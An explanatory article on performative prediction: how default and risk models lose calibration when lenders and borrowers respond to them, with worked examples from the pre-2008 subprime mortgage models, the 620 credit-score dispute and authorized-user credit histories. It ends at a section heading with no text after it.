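# How prediction models lose calibration when people and markets respond to them

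## What calibration means and how a model's own use can undo it

A prediction model assigns a probability to a future event, such as a borrower's default or a patient's return to hospital. The model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it puts at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Developers check this on past data before they release a model. Then people act on the forecasts. Lenders use them to set interest rates, doctors use them to choose treatments, and applicants find out what moves their score. Because of these responses, the past data may no longer describe what happens next, and the model can lose calibration even though the developer made no mistake and nothing else changed.

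### Calibration and ranking accuracy

A model f turns a borrower's features x (income, existing debts, payment record) into a probability of default, and y = 1 if the borrower defaults. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, defines calibration as Pr(y = 1 | f(x) = v) = v, which means that among borrowers given probability v, a fraction v default. This must hold at every v. If a model gives half its borrowers 10% and the other half 30%, but both halves default at 20%, the average forecast matches the overall default rate even though the forecast for each half is wrong. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call agreement of the averages "mean calibration" and agreement at each level "moderate calibration". A lender who prices loans one by one needs moderate calibration.

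A calibration curve plots predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. The table below gives invented figures for a model that sorts 4,000 loans into four groups in a test year and sorts another 4,000 the same way some years later.

| Predicted default probability | Loans per year | Defaults in the test year | Defaults in the later year |
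|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 60 (6%) |
| 8% | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 120 (12%) |
| 16% | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 240 (24%) |
| 32% | 1,000 | 320 (32%) | 480 (48%) |

All four points lie on the diagonal in the test year and above it in the later year, when the model understates the risk of default by a third at every level. The change is easy to see with groups of a thousand. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve. A small lender with a few dozen defaults a year will not have enough cases.

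The order of the groups has not changed, however, and riskier borrowers still get higher forecasts. Statisticians call this ability to rank borrowers "discrimination" and usually measure it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. For the loans in the table, the AUC rises from 0.73 in the test year to 0.75 in the later one, so a team that watched only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved. Conversely, a model that gave every borrower in the test year the average default rate of 15% would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish riskier borrowers from safer ones.

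Van Calster and colleagues report a validation of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients. The models had nearly the same AUC, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham would select 206. The AUC is also not a stable measure of a model's validity, because it also depends on the mix of cases, as *Model-Based ROC Curve* explains.

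### A correct forecast that stops being correct

Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers default when lenders have no forecast about them. A credit bureau studies their records, arrives at a forecast of 10%, and publishes it. Lenders charge more interest the higher the forecast, and dearer loans are harder to repay. Let the default probability be

0.10 + 0.5p,

where p is the published forecast. With p = 0.10 this comes to 0.15. Out of 1,000 borrowers 150 default, where the forecast implied 100. Testing on held-out records would not have exposed the problem, because those records come from a time when nobody set interest rates by the forecast.

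*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank in this position and calls such predictions performative. A prediction is performative when it, or a decision based on it, influences the data or outcomes the model predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" carries out an act rather than describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

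Standard machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution D, whatever model the developer picks. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with a function of the model's parameters θ, the numbers set during training. This function, the distribution map D(θ), gives the distribution of features and outcomes that arises when the model with parameters θ is in use. In the borrowers' example, the only parameter is p, and D(p) is a population in which a share 0.10 + 0.5p defaults. In the basic version of the map, a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of which models were in use before it.

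Performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is a case, meaning a person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for error. The parameters affect both the forecasts and the data on which the forecasts are scored. For example, on the old records, where 10% of borrowers default, the 10% forecast has an expected squared error of 0.09. On the data that follow its publication, where 15% default, the expected squared error is 0.13. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.0025 of that increase, which is the square of the five-point gap between the forecast and the new default rate. The rest arises because an event with a 15% chance is harder to predict than one with a 10% chance. A developer who tracks total loss could easily attribute the whole increase to borrowers becoming less predictable.

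The double role of θ opens a second way to score well. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), separates learning, which fits the current data, from steering, which moves the data to where errors are small. In the extreme case, a model that drove every borrower into default, and forecast exactly that, would have a performative risk of zero. It would also be perfectly calibrated, because calibration measures whether forecasts match outcomes, not whether using them helped anyone.

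### Model-caused drift and outside drift

Data also change for reasons unconnected with any model. A recession raises defaults whatever the bureau publishes. Van Calster and colleagues mention fertility treatment, where European clinics have been transferring fewer embryos at a time and freezing more for later, which may disrupt models that predict success. Change that would have happened without the model is outside drift (exogenous or intrinsic drift in the literature), and change caused by the model's deployment is model-caused drift (endogenous or performative drift). Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, point out that traditional drift detectors, which signal that data have changed, cannot tell the two kinds of drift apart.

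In practice the two usually arrive together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both into one formula:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t.

P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect, and α_t, between 0 and 1, sets its weight at time t. Suppose 60% of this year's loans go to borrowers who are affected by the 10% forecast and default at 15%, and 40% go to borrowers who are unaffected by it and default at 20% in a downturn. The overall default rate is then 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 20% = 17%. The lender sees that defaults are seven points above the forecast but cannot tell from that gap how much of it the forecast caused. The formula also simplifies by placing every loan in one population or the other, whereas a real borrower can face a higher interest rate and a recession at once.

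*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the mix of people changes but their features relate to outcomes as before, from concept shift, in which that relation changes. A model that had the right probability for every possible patient would stay calibrated through any covariate shift. Van Calster and colleagues regard that standard as utopian, with good reason. A score of 20% normally covers people with different risks, perhaps half at 10% and half at 30%. If deployment attracts more of the higher-risk people, the observed rate rises above 20% even though no individual's risk has changed.

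### Four routes from deployment to changed data

People may change the inputs a model uses to assess them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books after learning that a model of student success counts the books in the home. The purchase raises the student's forecast. If such purchases don't help students, those with high forecasts will succeed less often than predicted. Credit applicants can also adjust their payment patterns, and a hospital patient who knows that "high-risk" people receive extra follow-up care may exaggerate symptoms. Researchers study this behavior under the name strategic classification. The behavior doesn't always damage calibration, because someone who pays off a debt to improve a credit score may become a safer borrower, in which case predicted and actual risk fall together.

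Decisions can alter outcomes, as the interest rate did in the bureau's case. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study predictions that determine interventions, which then influence outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, write the probability of the outcome as p*(x, ŷ), a function of the person's features x and the prediction ŷ that the person receives. A business denied a loan because a model predicts it will fail may then fail because it didn't get the loan. A patient who receives palliative instead of curative care may die as a result. Some institutions want their predictions to change outcomes. US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that forecasts conditional on the interest rate could solve the problem for loans, but they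 consider strategic changes to the inputs harder to fix.

A bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes, so its decisions determine which outcomes enter its records. Fybish and Susnjak list this among the feedback loops that distort later training data. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a forecast default risk of 20%, and the forecast is right. A loan officer reads their files and approves the 500 who look soundest. Of these, 60 default, while 140 of the 500 rejected applicants would have defaulted. The bank's records show a default rate of 12% against a forecast of 20%, although no applicant's behavior or risk changed. An officer who approved on the forecast alone would avoid this distortion, since the approved loans at each forecast level would be typical of that level. But the bank would have no repayment records beyond the cutoff, so the calibration curve would stop there.

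Finally, competitors may act on the same signal and use up the advantage it predicted. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert who all take the road their navigation system lists as fastest, and congest it. In a stock market, if a model shows that a certain type of share tends to rise next month, funds that trust the finding buy this month, which raises the price early and leaves less of the gain. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites a similar effect in housing, where price estimates by Zillow, a US property website, influence actual sales. A firm's forecasts can therefore become less accurate because of what other firms do, and the cause is hard to classify. The drift is model-caused if rivals copied the firm's published signal but outside drift if they discovered the signal independently, and the firm's data might look the same either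 way.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling when the response to it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating when the response makes it less likely. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. A high predicted chance of death can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A high predicted chance of readmission can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

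These terms describe the direction of the effect, not whether the forecast ends up correct. The bureau's 10% forecast is self-fulfilling because it adds to defaults, yet it ends up five points too low. The readmission forecast ends up too high. If follow-up care cuts readmissions from 40% to 25% among patients with a forecast of 40%, the model looks poorly calibrated, even though the hospital got the result it wanted. The mortality forecast is more troubling because the calibration curve may show no error, even when patients who might have lived are recorded as deaths that the model predicted.

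### The idea before machine learning

Economists worried about such effects long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because a forecast published with authority would cause activity that changed the outcome. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gave the self-fulfilling prophecy its name and illustrated it with a solvent bank that fails in 1932 because depositors believe a rumor that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term more narrowly than people do now, since the belief had to be false at first and come true through the behavior it provoked. He explained that the error persists because "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". A footnote calls the opposite case, in which a prediction makes itself false, the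 "suicidal prophecy". Herbert Simon's work on election forecasts and *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954), which dealt with prices, later answered Morgenstern by arguing that a public forecast can in principle come true even when people react to it.

Economists described the problem in economic policy in the 1970s. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Kehrenberg and colleagues do not reduce performativity to this law, since the drivers on the congested road were not manipulating anything. Robert Lucas's 1976 critique concerned the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Their parameters summarized how firms and households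 had behaved under earlier policies, and people change their behavior when policy changes. Past data might show low unemployment alongside high inflation, but if a central bank tried to exploit the pattern with permanently higher inflation, firms would come to expect it and adjust their hiring. A default model fitted to loans made under one lending rule has the same weakness when the rule changes. In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), the investor George Soros applied a similar idea to markets, which he called reflexivity. He argued that traders' beliefs move prices, and that prices in turn affect the businesses the beliefs are about, for instance by making it cheaper for a company to raise money. Grunberg had already complained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that writers applied "reflexive prediction" to quite distinct phenomena.

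Perdomo and colleagues formalized the idea for machine learning in 2020, using the distribution map as their main device, and gave conditions under which repeated retraining converges. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner identify two differences from the economists' earlier work. A model issues a separate prediction for each person, whereas Morgenstern had in mind one central forecast for a whole economy, and the response can change people's features as well as their outcomes. The distribution map can represent nearly any response, including strategic behavior. Kim and Perdomo point out that, because the map is so general, the methods available when they wrote could find the model with the lowest performative risk only under strong assumptions about how the population responds.

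## Mortgage default models in the US securitization boom

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, US lenders sold most of their riskiest home loans to investors, who relied on statistical models that forecast far too few defaults. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) attribute part of the error to lenders, who chose borrowers less carefully once they could sell loans based on a few reported numbers. They present the episode as an example of the Lucas critique.

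### What investors could see

In securitization, a lender makes mortgages and sells them to a buyer, who pools thousands of them and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. Losses fall first on the riskiest claims, while the safest are rated AAA, the highest rating. Diamond and Rajan (2008), in *The Credit Crisis*, explain why securitization appealed to investors abroad, who would find a single American mortgage hard to manage and judge but could comfortably hold an AAA claim on a large pool. Lenders securitized about 30% of new subprime loans (loans to borrowers with recent credit trouble) in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

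Investors received a short record of each loan, including the borrower's FICO score (a credit score based on debts and payment history) and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). Economists call such facts hard information because an outsider can verify them. A loan officer who interviews the applicant can also learn that her job is insecure, that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house, or that she has income she can't document. This is soft information, which the officer can't prove to a distant investor. Default models such as LEVELS, from the rating agency Standard & Poor's, used only hard information.

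### Why lenders stopped collecting the rest

Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio, but 900 have a 5% chance of default and 100 have a 50% chance. A lender can tell them apart only by interviewing them. A lender that keeps its loans will pay for the interviews because it bears the losses. It lends to the 900, and 45 of them default. A model fitted to these records predicts that borrowers with this score and ratio will default 5% of the time.

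Now the lender sells its loans. An investor who trusts the 5% figure pays as much for a bad loan as for a good one, so the lender profits by approving all 1,000 applicants. Of these, 95 default, or 9.5%. The lender would not resume interviews even if investors expected 9.5% and paid accordingly, because it can't prove that it screened and would receive the lower price either way. The applicants are the same and their reported data are accurate, but the old forecast is now about half the true rate.

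The loan officer in the previous section made a correct forecast look too high by approving only the soundest half of the applicants. Here the reverse happened, because officers' judgment shaped the training data but lenders then stopped using that judgment when they made loans.

In their formal model, Rajan and colleagues let α be the chance that the lender sells any given loan. Soft information is worth collecting only when the hard information leaves real doubt about the borrower. They prove that an equilibrium in which lenders collect it in those doubtful cases exists only if α is at or below some threshold, and that an equilibrium in which they never collect it exists only if α is at or above some threshold. Two testable predictions follow from the argument. As securitization grows, interest rates should follow the reported variables more closely, and an old default model should fail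 mainly where soft information mattered most, among borrowers with low credit scores, high loan-to-value ratios and little documentation.

It is unclear how much of this drift the default models caused. They helped investors price loans to people they had never met, which made lax screening profitable. But the formal model takes α as given, and securitization also grew because it frees up a bank's capital and because investors wanted new securities when the US Treasury had stopped issuing 30-year bonds. None of the tests separates the effect of the default models from the effect of selling loans.

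### What came to determine interest rates

Rajan and colleagues studied about 2.9 million securitized subprime loans for home purchases, issued from 1997 to 2006. For each year, they measured how much of the variation in interest rates the credit score and loan-to-value ratio could explain. The share rose from 3% in 1997 to 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and 50% in 2006. One possible explanation is that lenders came to rely less on soft information. Bank mergers could also explain the rise, because large banks rely more on hard information, but the result held among banks that had not merged.

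Interest rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score. For scores from 500 to 599, the standard deviation of rates fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year, or 6.8% of its average. For scores of 600 and above, it fell by about 0.05 points a year, or 2.5%. More standardized contracts could explain some narrowing, but they don't obviously explain why it was greatest among the borrowers for whom an interview would have been most informative.

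The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), adds that the interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased. This fits the mechanism, because a rate that reflects a loan officer's private judgment contains information about risk that the credit score doesn't, while a rate set from the reported variables alone adds no information to them.

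### A model fitted before the boom

For the main test, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to 267,511 loans issued from 1997 to 2000. Lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans on average in those years. The inputs were the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type, any penalty for early repayment, and level of documentation. They used the same fitted model to forecast defaults within two years on loans issued from 2001 to 2006. In the table, the mean forecast is the actual default rate minus the mean error they report.

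| Year of loan | Mean forecast | Actual default rate | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The forecast halved between 2001 and 2004, while the actual default rate fell only slightly. Borrowers looked safer on paper, with the average credit score rising from 611 to 639. Lower interest rates may also explain part of the fall in the forecast. The loan's interest rate is an input to the model, and US mortgage rates fell by about two percentage points between 2000 and 2003. With the fitted coefficient for fully documented loans, 0.231 per point, a two-point fall lowers a 12% forecast to about 8%, even if the borrower is no safer. That effect would be outside drift, and the fixed model can't be used to separate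 it from the effect of weaker screening.

The model's ranking of loans by risk seems to have worsened too. Its pseudo-R², which measures how well the forecasts accounted for which loans defaulted, fell from 7% in the fitting years to about 3% for 2001 loans and 1% for 2006 loans. In the previous section's invented loan table, the order of the groups stayed the same, but here the lenders had stopped using information that distinguished borrowers with the same score.

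As a control, Rajan and colleagues repeated the exercise entirely within the early years, using loans with little or no proof of income. Models fitted to the preceding years underpredicted the default rate by 0.9 percentage points for 1999 loans and 1.0 for 2000 loans, when the actual rates were 11.0% and 11.9%. Neither error was clearly different from zero, so forecasting a new year does not by itself explain the model's failure in later years.

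As the theory predicts, the later errors were larger at low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. For 2006 loans, a credit score 70 points higher was associated with an error about a third smaller. The errors also grew more for low-documentation loans than for loans with full proof of income and assets. Rajan and colleagues fitted a separate model for each group and refitted both every year on all earlier loans. For 2002 loans, the shortfall was about 2.8 points in both groups. For 2004 loans, it was 5.2 points with low documentation and 3.5 with full documentation, and for 2006 loans it was 20.1 and 9.8.

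### Falling house prices and other explanations

Rajan and colleagues accept that falling house prices caused many of the defaults on 2005 and 2006 loans. But the fixed model had already underpredicted defaults on loans issued in 2004 or before by 4 to 8 points. Those loans had completed their two-year window by the end of 2006, and the national Case-Shiller house price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

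For the later loans, they gave the model information that no forecaster could have had, the actual growth of house prices in the borrower's state over the following two years. Together with yearly refitting, this cut the shortfall from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, so about 60% of the error remained for 2005 and 40% for 2006. Some of the remaining error could still be due to the housing crash, because the model learned the effect of house prices mostly from years in which they rose and may understate the damage from a fall.

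The comparison by documentation helps here because both kinds of loan were concentrated in mostly the same places. About 82% of the zip codes with the most loans of each kind appeared on both lists. A local fall in house prices would have affected both groups, though perhaps not equally. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe low-documentation loans as designed for self-employed people without tax returns, whose incomes may be less secure in a downturn. When Rajan and colleagues added house price growth to the separate models, the errors for 2005 and 2006 shrank in both groups but remained larger for low-documentation loans.

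House prices and lax screening may also have reinforced each other. Investors who bought a mortgage could usually return it to the lender if it defaulted within three months, which gave lenders some reason to care about loan quality. Diamond and Rajan point out that rising prices weakened this incentive, since a struggling homeowner could borrow against the house to keep up the payments.

Cheaper funding could also have led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, but a careful lender would have charged those borrowers more, making interest rates at a given score spread out rather than converge. Rajan and colleagues also looked for signs that borrowers had inflated their own scores, and found the opposite of the pattern that would explain the errors.

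Later loans pose a harder problem for their account. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested logistic regression and machine-learning models on mortgages made from 2004 to 2016, including loans that banks kept. Both kinds of model could be very inaccurate on loans from other years, even after 2008, when private firms had almost stopped securitizing mortgages. They attribute the failures to shifts in the relationship between the facts on an application and what happens to borrowers later, such as changes in the value of their homes. A default model can evidently fail badly without any change in lenders' incentives. The evidence that lenders adapted is therefore less the size of the errors than which loans they affected and what happened to interest rates.

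### The dispute over the 620 cutoff

A more direct test would compare nearly identical borrowers whose loans differ only in how easily the lender can sell them. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues thought they had found such a comparison in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2009; full paper 2010). As a rule of thumb, investors were cautious about loans to borrowers with FICO scores below 620, so a loan at 621 was easier to sell than one at 619, though the two borrowers were almost equally creditworthy.

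Keys and colleagues studied a sample of more than a million home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, more than twice as many securitized loans lay just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above the cutoff defaulted within two years more often, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points where the average default rate was 5%, even though their higher scores should have made them slightly safer. Borrower characteristics and loan terms changed smoothly through the cutoff, and the researchers concluded that lenders had screened less where they could sell loans more easily.

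Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, reject that reading because the cutoff came from instructions to lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac, one of the two large government-sponsored companies that buy US mortgages, told lenders to review applicants below 620 particularly closely. Its counterpart, Fannie Mae, issued similar guidance, and both companies built the cutoff into the software lenders used to assess applications. Lenders would then have screened applicants above 620 less closely even if they had kept every loan.

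The original evidence was also incomplete because Keys and colleagues had data only on securitized loans. They could count those loans but could not calculate what share of all loans lenders sold. If a lender makes 100 loans at a credit score of 619 and sells 90, and makes 200 at 620 and sells 180, the number of securitized loans doubles, but the lender still has a 10% chance of keeping any loan that turns out bad. In a 2011 draft, Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans kept by lenders. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from 23.2%, but the share securitized fell by 0.6 percentage points. The lending cutoff at 620 persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private securitization market had shut down.

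Keys and colleagues replied that pooling loans sold to private buyers with loans sold to the two companies had hidden the jump in securitization. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, since 18% of the loans in that sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), a later study with data on bank-held loans, again found weaker screening of low-documentation subprime loans, linked both to the share securitized and to how quickly lenders could sell. Bubb and Kaufman object to singling out these loans, arguing that asking for few documents is itself a form of lax screening.

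The evidence so far favors Bubb and Kaufman's interpretation of the 620 credit score cutoff. Lenders had a separate reason to change their behavior at that score, so the cutoff can't isolate the effect of selling loans. This criticism doesn't affect the tests by Rajan and colleagues, which don't depend on the cutoff, but it removes what had looked like the cleanest causal evidence for the mechanism.

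### What a developer could have monitored

The raw default rate fell from 16.0% for 2001 loans to 11.9% for 2003 loans, which would have been falsely reassuring. Only a comparison with the forecasts showed that the model was getting worse, and that comparison required two years of outcomes. These were complete at the end of 2003 for 2001 loans and at the end of 2005 for 2003 loans. By the later date, lenders had already issued most of the loans that went on to fail. A calibration check split by documentation would have shown a gap of only one point between the two groups of 2003 loans.

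Frequent refitting would have helped less than the published errors suggest. Yearly refitting reduced the shortfall for 2005 loans from 14.7 points to 8.3, but the refitted model used two-year outcomes for loans issued through 2004, which nobody had until the end of 2006. At the start of 2005, a developer had complete outcomes only for loans issued through 2002. Rajan and colleagues also warn that adding more years of history can make the problem worse by mixing periods in which lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training data from a mix of economic conditions generally made logistic models more stable, though it did little for the machine-learning method they tested. Such data can help a model predict defaults in another recession, but not after an unprecedented change in lending practice.

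Some warning signs were visible before the defaults. By the end of 2003, a developer with the loan records could have seen that the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained 32% of the variation in interest rates, up from 14% in 2000, and that low-documentation loans had grown from 24% to 39% of the total. A trade publication also tracked the share of subprime loans that lenders securitized. These figures could not show how far defaults would rise, but together they were a reason to distrust a model fitted to older loans and to add a margin to its forecasts. Rajan and colleagues recommend such a margin while data from the new conditions accumulate. Rating agencies apparently added little margin. In 2005 and 2006, the cushion protecting AAA investors from losses was hardly larger in pools where the old model would turn out to be most wrong. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults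 on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007.

To test whether lenders were the cause, a developer could have compared lenders that sold few of their loans with lenders that sold nearly all of them, matching borrowers on reported data, region and year. If the two groups attracted similar applicants, a widening gap in defaults would have suggested that the cause was screening rather than the economy. Comparing sold and unsold loans from the same lender would not have worked if the buyer picked loans at random after approval, because the lender would have screened both sets the same way. Rajan and colleagues had no figures on how much each lender sold, so they used totals for the whole market.

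## Consumer credit scores and the borrowers who respond to them

The mortgage models failed partly because lenders changed how they screened applicants, but borrowers can react to a model too. Lenders use consumer credit scores to help decide who gets a loan and at what rate, so people try to raise theirs. They can do this by paying bills on time, which probably also makes them safer borrowers, or by renting a stranger's credit history, which changes nothing but the score. A lender's data may look much the same in both cases until the loans come due.

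### From a credit record to odds of default

The exact formula for the FICO score, the best-known American credit score, is secret, but the Federal Reserve built a similar model to imitate industry practice. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes the model. Fed staff took about 300,000 credit records from June 2003 and checked how the same people had paid by the end of 2004. Those who fell at least 90 days behind on any account counted as "bad", and those who kept up their payments as "good". From 312 summary measures, such as the age of the oldest account, an algorithm chose those that best separated the two groups. It divided each measure into ranges and estimated a weight for each. People with no more than two accounts ("thin" files) had their own equation, as did people with serious past credit problems.

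The Fed converted the results to percentiles from 0 to 100. Commercial scores usually have a different scale. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) describes a common method, which turns the model's output into log odds and then into points:

score = A + B ln(odds).

The odds are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. Developers choose B so that a set number of points doubles the odds. In FICO's illustration, the odds are 10 to 1 at a score of 660 and 3 to 1 at 620. A line through those two values has a B of about 33, so the odds double every 23 points. The default probability is 1/(1 + odds), or 9.1% at 660 and 25% at 620.

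FICO states that it designs its credit score to rank borrowers, not to give a fixed estimate of risk, and that the odds of default at a given score shift over time. A lender that prices loans by default risk therefore has to estimate the probability of default at each score from its own recent loans, and those estimates can lose calibration.

### Rented credit histories

An authorized user can spend on another person's credit card without owing the debt. Since 1975 the Federal Reserve's Regulation B has required card issuers to report such accounts for spouses, and lenders to consider them. The Federal Reserve adopted the rule in response to complaints from women who couldn't get credit because their joint accounts appeared only under their husbands' names. Issuers generally report all authorized users without noting which are spouses, so a scoring model can't distinguish spouses from other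 users. When a user is added, the account's full history also appears on that person's record at once, including the years before they joined.

Around 2007, companies began to sell places on other people's credit card accounts. The buyer paid a fee, the account holder took a share, and the buyer never received a card. To see how much this could raise a score, Avery and colleagues added an imaginary account to each of 232,467 real credit records. The account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. Scores rose by an average of 6.9 points on the Fed's 100-point scale. For people whose oldest account was under two years old, the average score rose from 37.9 to 60.3. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up a category, but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent delinquencies did.

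According to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*, the gain from becoming an authorized user could reach 400 points in older FICO versions. FICO, which supplied testimony for a Federal Trade Commission case against a credit-repair company, ran simulations in which adding a clean, established account rarely lifted a low score into the 700s within a short time. Both can be true, since 400 points is a maximum and the simulations describe typical buyers with damaged records.

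On June 5, 2007, Fair Isaac announced that the next version of its score, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts (Inman, 2007). The company said the new formula would still predict better than the old one. Some lenders then told Fair Isaac that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements, required them to count these accounts, especially for spouses, according to American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08*. On July 31, 2008, Fair Isaac (2008) restored the accounts and announced a patent-pending method to reduce the effect of "intentional tampering" while preserving the benefit for an estimated 50 million genuine users. TransUnion, one of the three large US credit bureaus, later advertised the same protection when it launched the score.

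It is unclear how much the trade harmed calibration. Avery and colleagues measured how much buyers' scores rose, but not how well the buyers later repaid their debts. They mention a 2007 study by the rating agency Fitch, which found authorized-user accounts on the records of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on mortgages. But more than a third of people with a usable credit record had such accounts, so finding them among defaulters proves little without a comparison with borrowers who repaid.

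### How gaming raises a band's default rate

Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out a general theory of such behavior in *Strategic Classification* (2016), which treats scoring as a game with two moves. The lender commits to a rule, and applicants who know it then change their features as far as the benefit justifies the effort or expense.

In a simple version, the score is θ·x, a weighted sum of the applicant's features x. An applicant can report new features x′ at a cost that grows with the square of the change, and chooses x′ to maximize

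θ·x′ − c‖x′ − x‖².

The number c sets how expensive changes are. Setting the derivative with respect to x′ to zero gives θ − 2c(x′ − x) = 0, so

x′ = x + θ/(2c).

The applicant changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the score rises by ‖θ‖²/(2c). Suppose the score rises by 6 points for each year of age of the oldest account and 8 points for each $1,000 of unused credit, and c = 2.5. The applicant adds 1.2 years and $1,600, for a gain of 7.2 + 12.8 = 20 points. The effort required offsets 10 of those points, leaving a net benefit of 10.

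If every applicant does this and nobody's risk changes, a borrower who now scores 660 would have scored 640 before. With the odds from FICO's illustration, default rates change as follows.

| Score shown | Default rate before gaming | Default rate after everyone gains 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 15.4% | 25.0% |
| 660 | 9.1% | 15.4% |
| 680 | 5.2% | 9.1% |

If every borrower gains 20 points, their ranking doesn't change, so a lender that noticed could subtract 20 points. The damage lasts longer when gaming the score is easier for some borrowers than for others. Suppose there are 1,000 people at each score, and a random quarter of them can gain 20 points without becoming less likely to default. The 660 band then holds 750 people who belong there and 250 who came up from 640. About 107 of them default instead of 91. The lender can restore calibration on average by raising its forecast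 for the band to 10.7%, but the 750 then pay for the risk of the 250, because the lender can't tell the two groups apart by score.

In the original theory, an applicant benefits from a higher score only by crossing the approval cutoff. People far above the cutoff have no reason to game their scores and people far below can't reach it, so those who game end up just above it. An unusual cluster of applicants there suggests gaming. The lender can raise the cutoff, but then honest applicants between the old cutoff and the new one must also game their scores or be denied loans.

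### Bands that change without any gaming

Default rates within a score band can rise without any gaming, as happened after the pandemic. Relief programs let many Americans postpone payments without damage to their credit records, and the share of people with scores below 620 fell from about 23% to 18%. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) found that 15.2% of subprime auto loan balances were delinquent, or at least 30 days late, in the third quarter of 2023. When they sorted borrowers by their scores from the end of 2019 instead, the figure was 10.4%. The delinquency rate across all auto loans was 3.5% either way.

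Better borrowers had left the subprime band, so those who remained were riskier on average. The age of the scores may also explain part of the gap, since a score nearly four years old separates risky borrowers from safe ones less accurately than a recent score, which makes the bottom band look safer. In either case, the band's delinquency rate overstated how much borrowers' finances had worsened.

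Borrowers whose scores rose also turned out to be riskier than their new scores suggested. Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion study* reports that borrowers who had recently moved up to a higher score and took out personal loans in the third quarter of 2021 had delinquency rates like those of pre-pandemic borrowers with scores 25 points lower. For auto loans, the difference was 10 points. The gaming model predicts this pattern, but the main cause here was government relief, which would have come whether or not anyone used credit scores.

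### An experiment with borrowers who saw their scores

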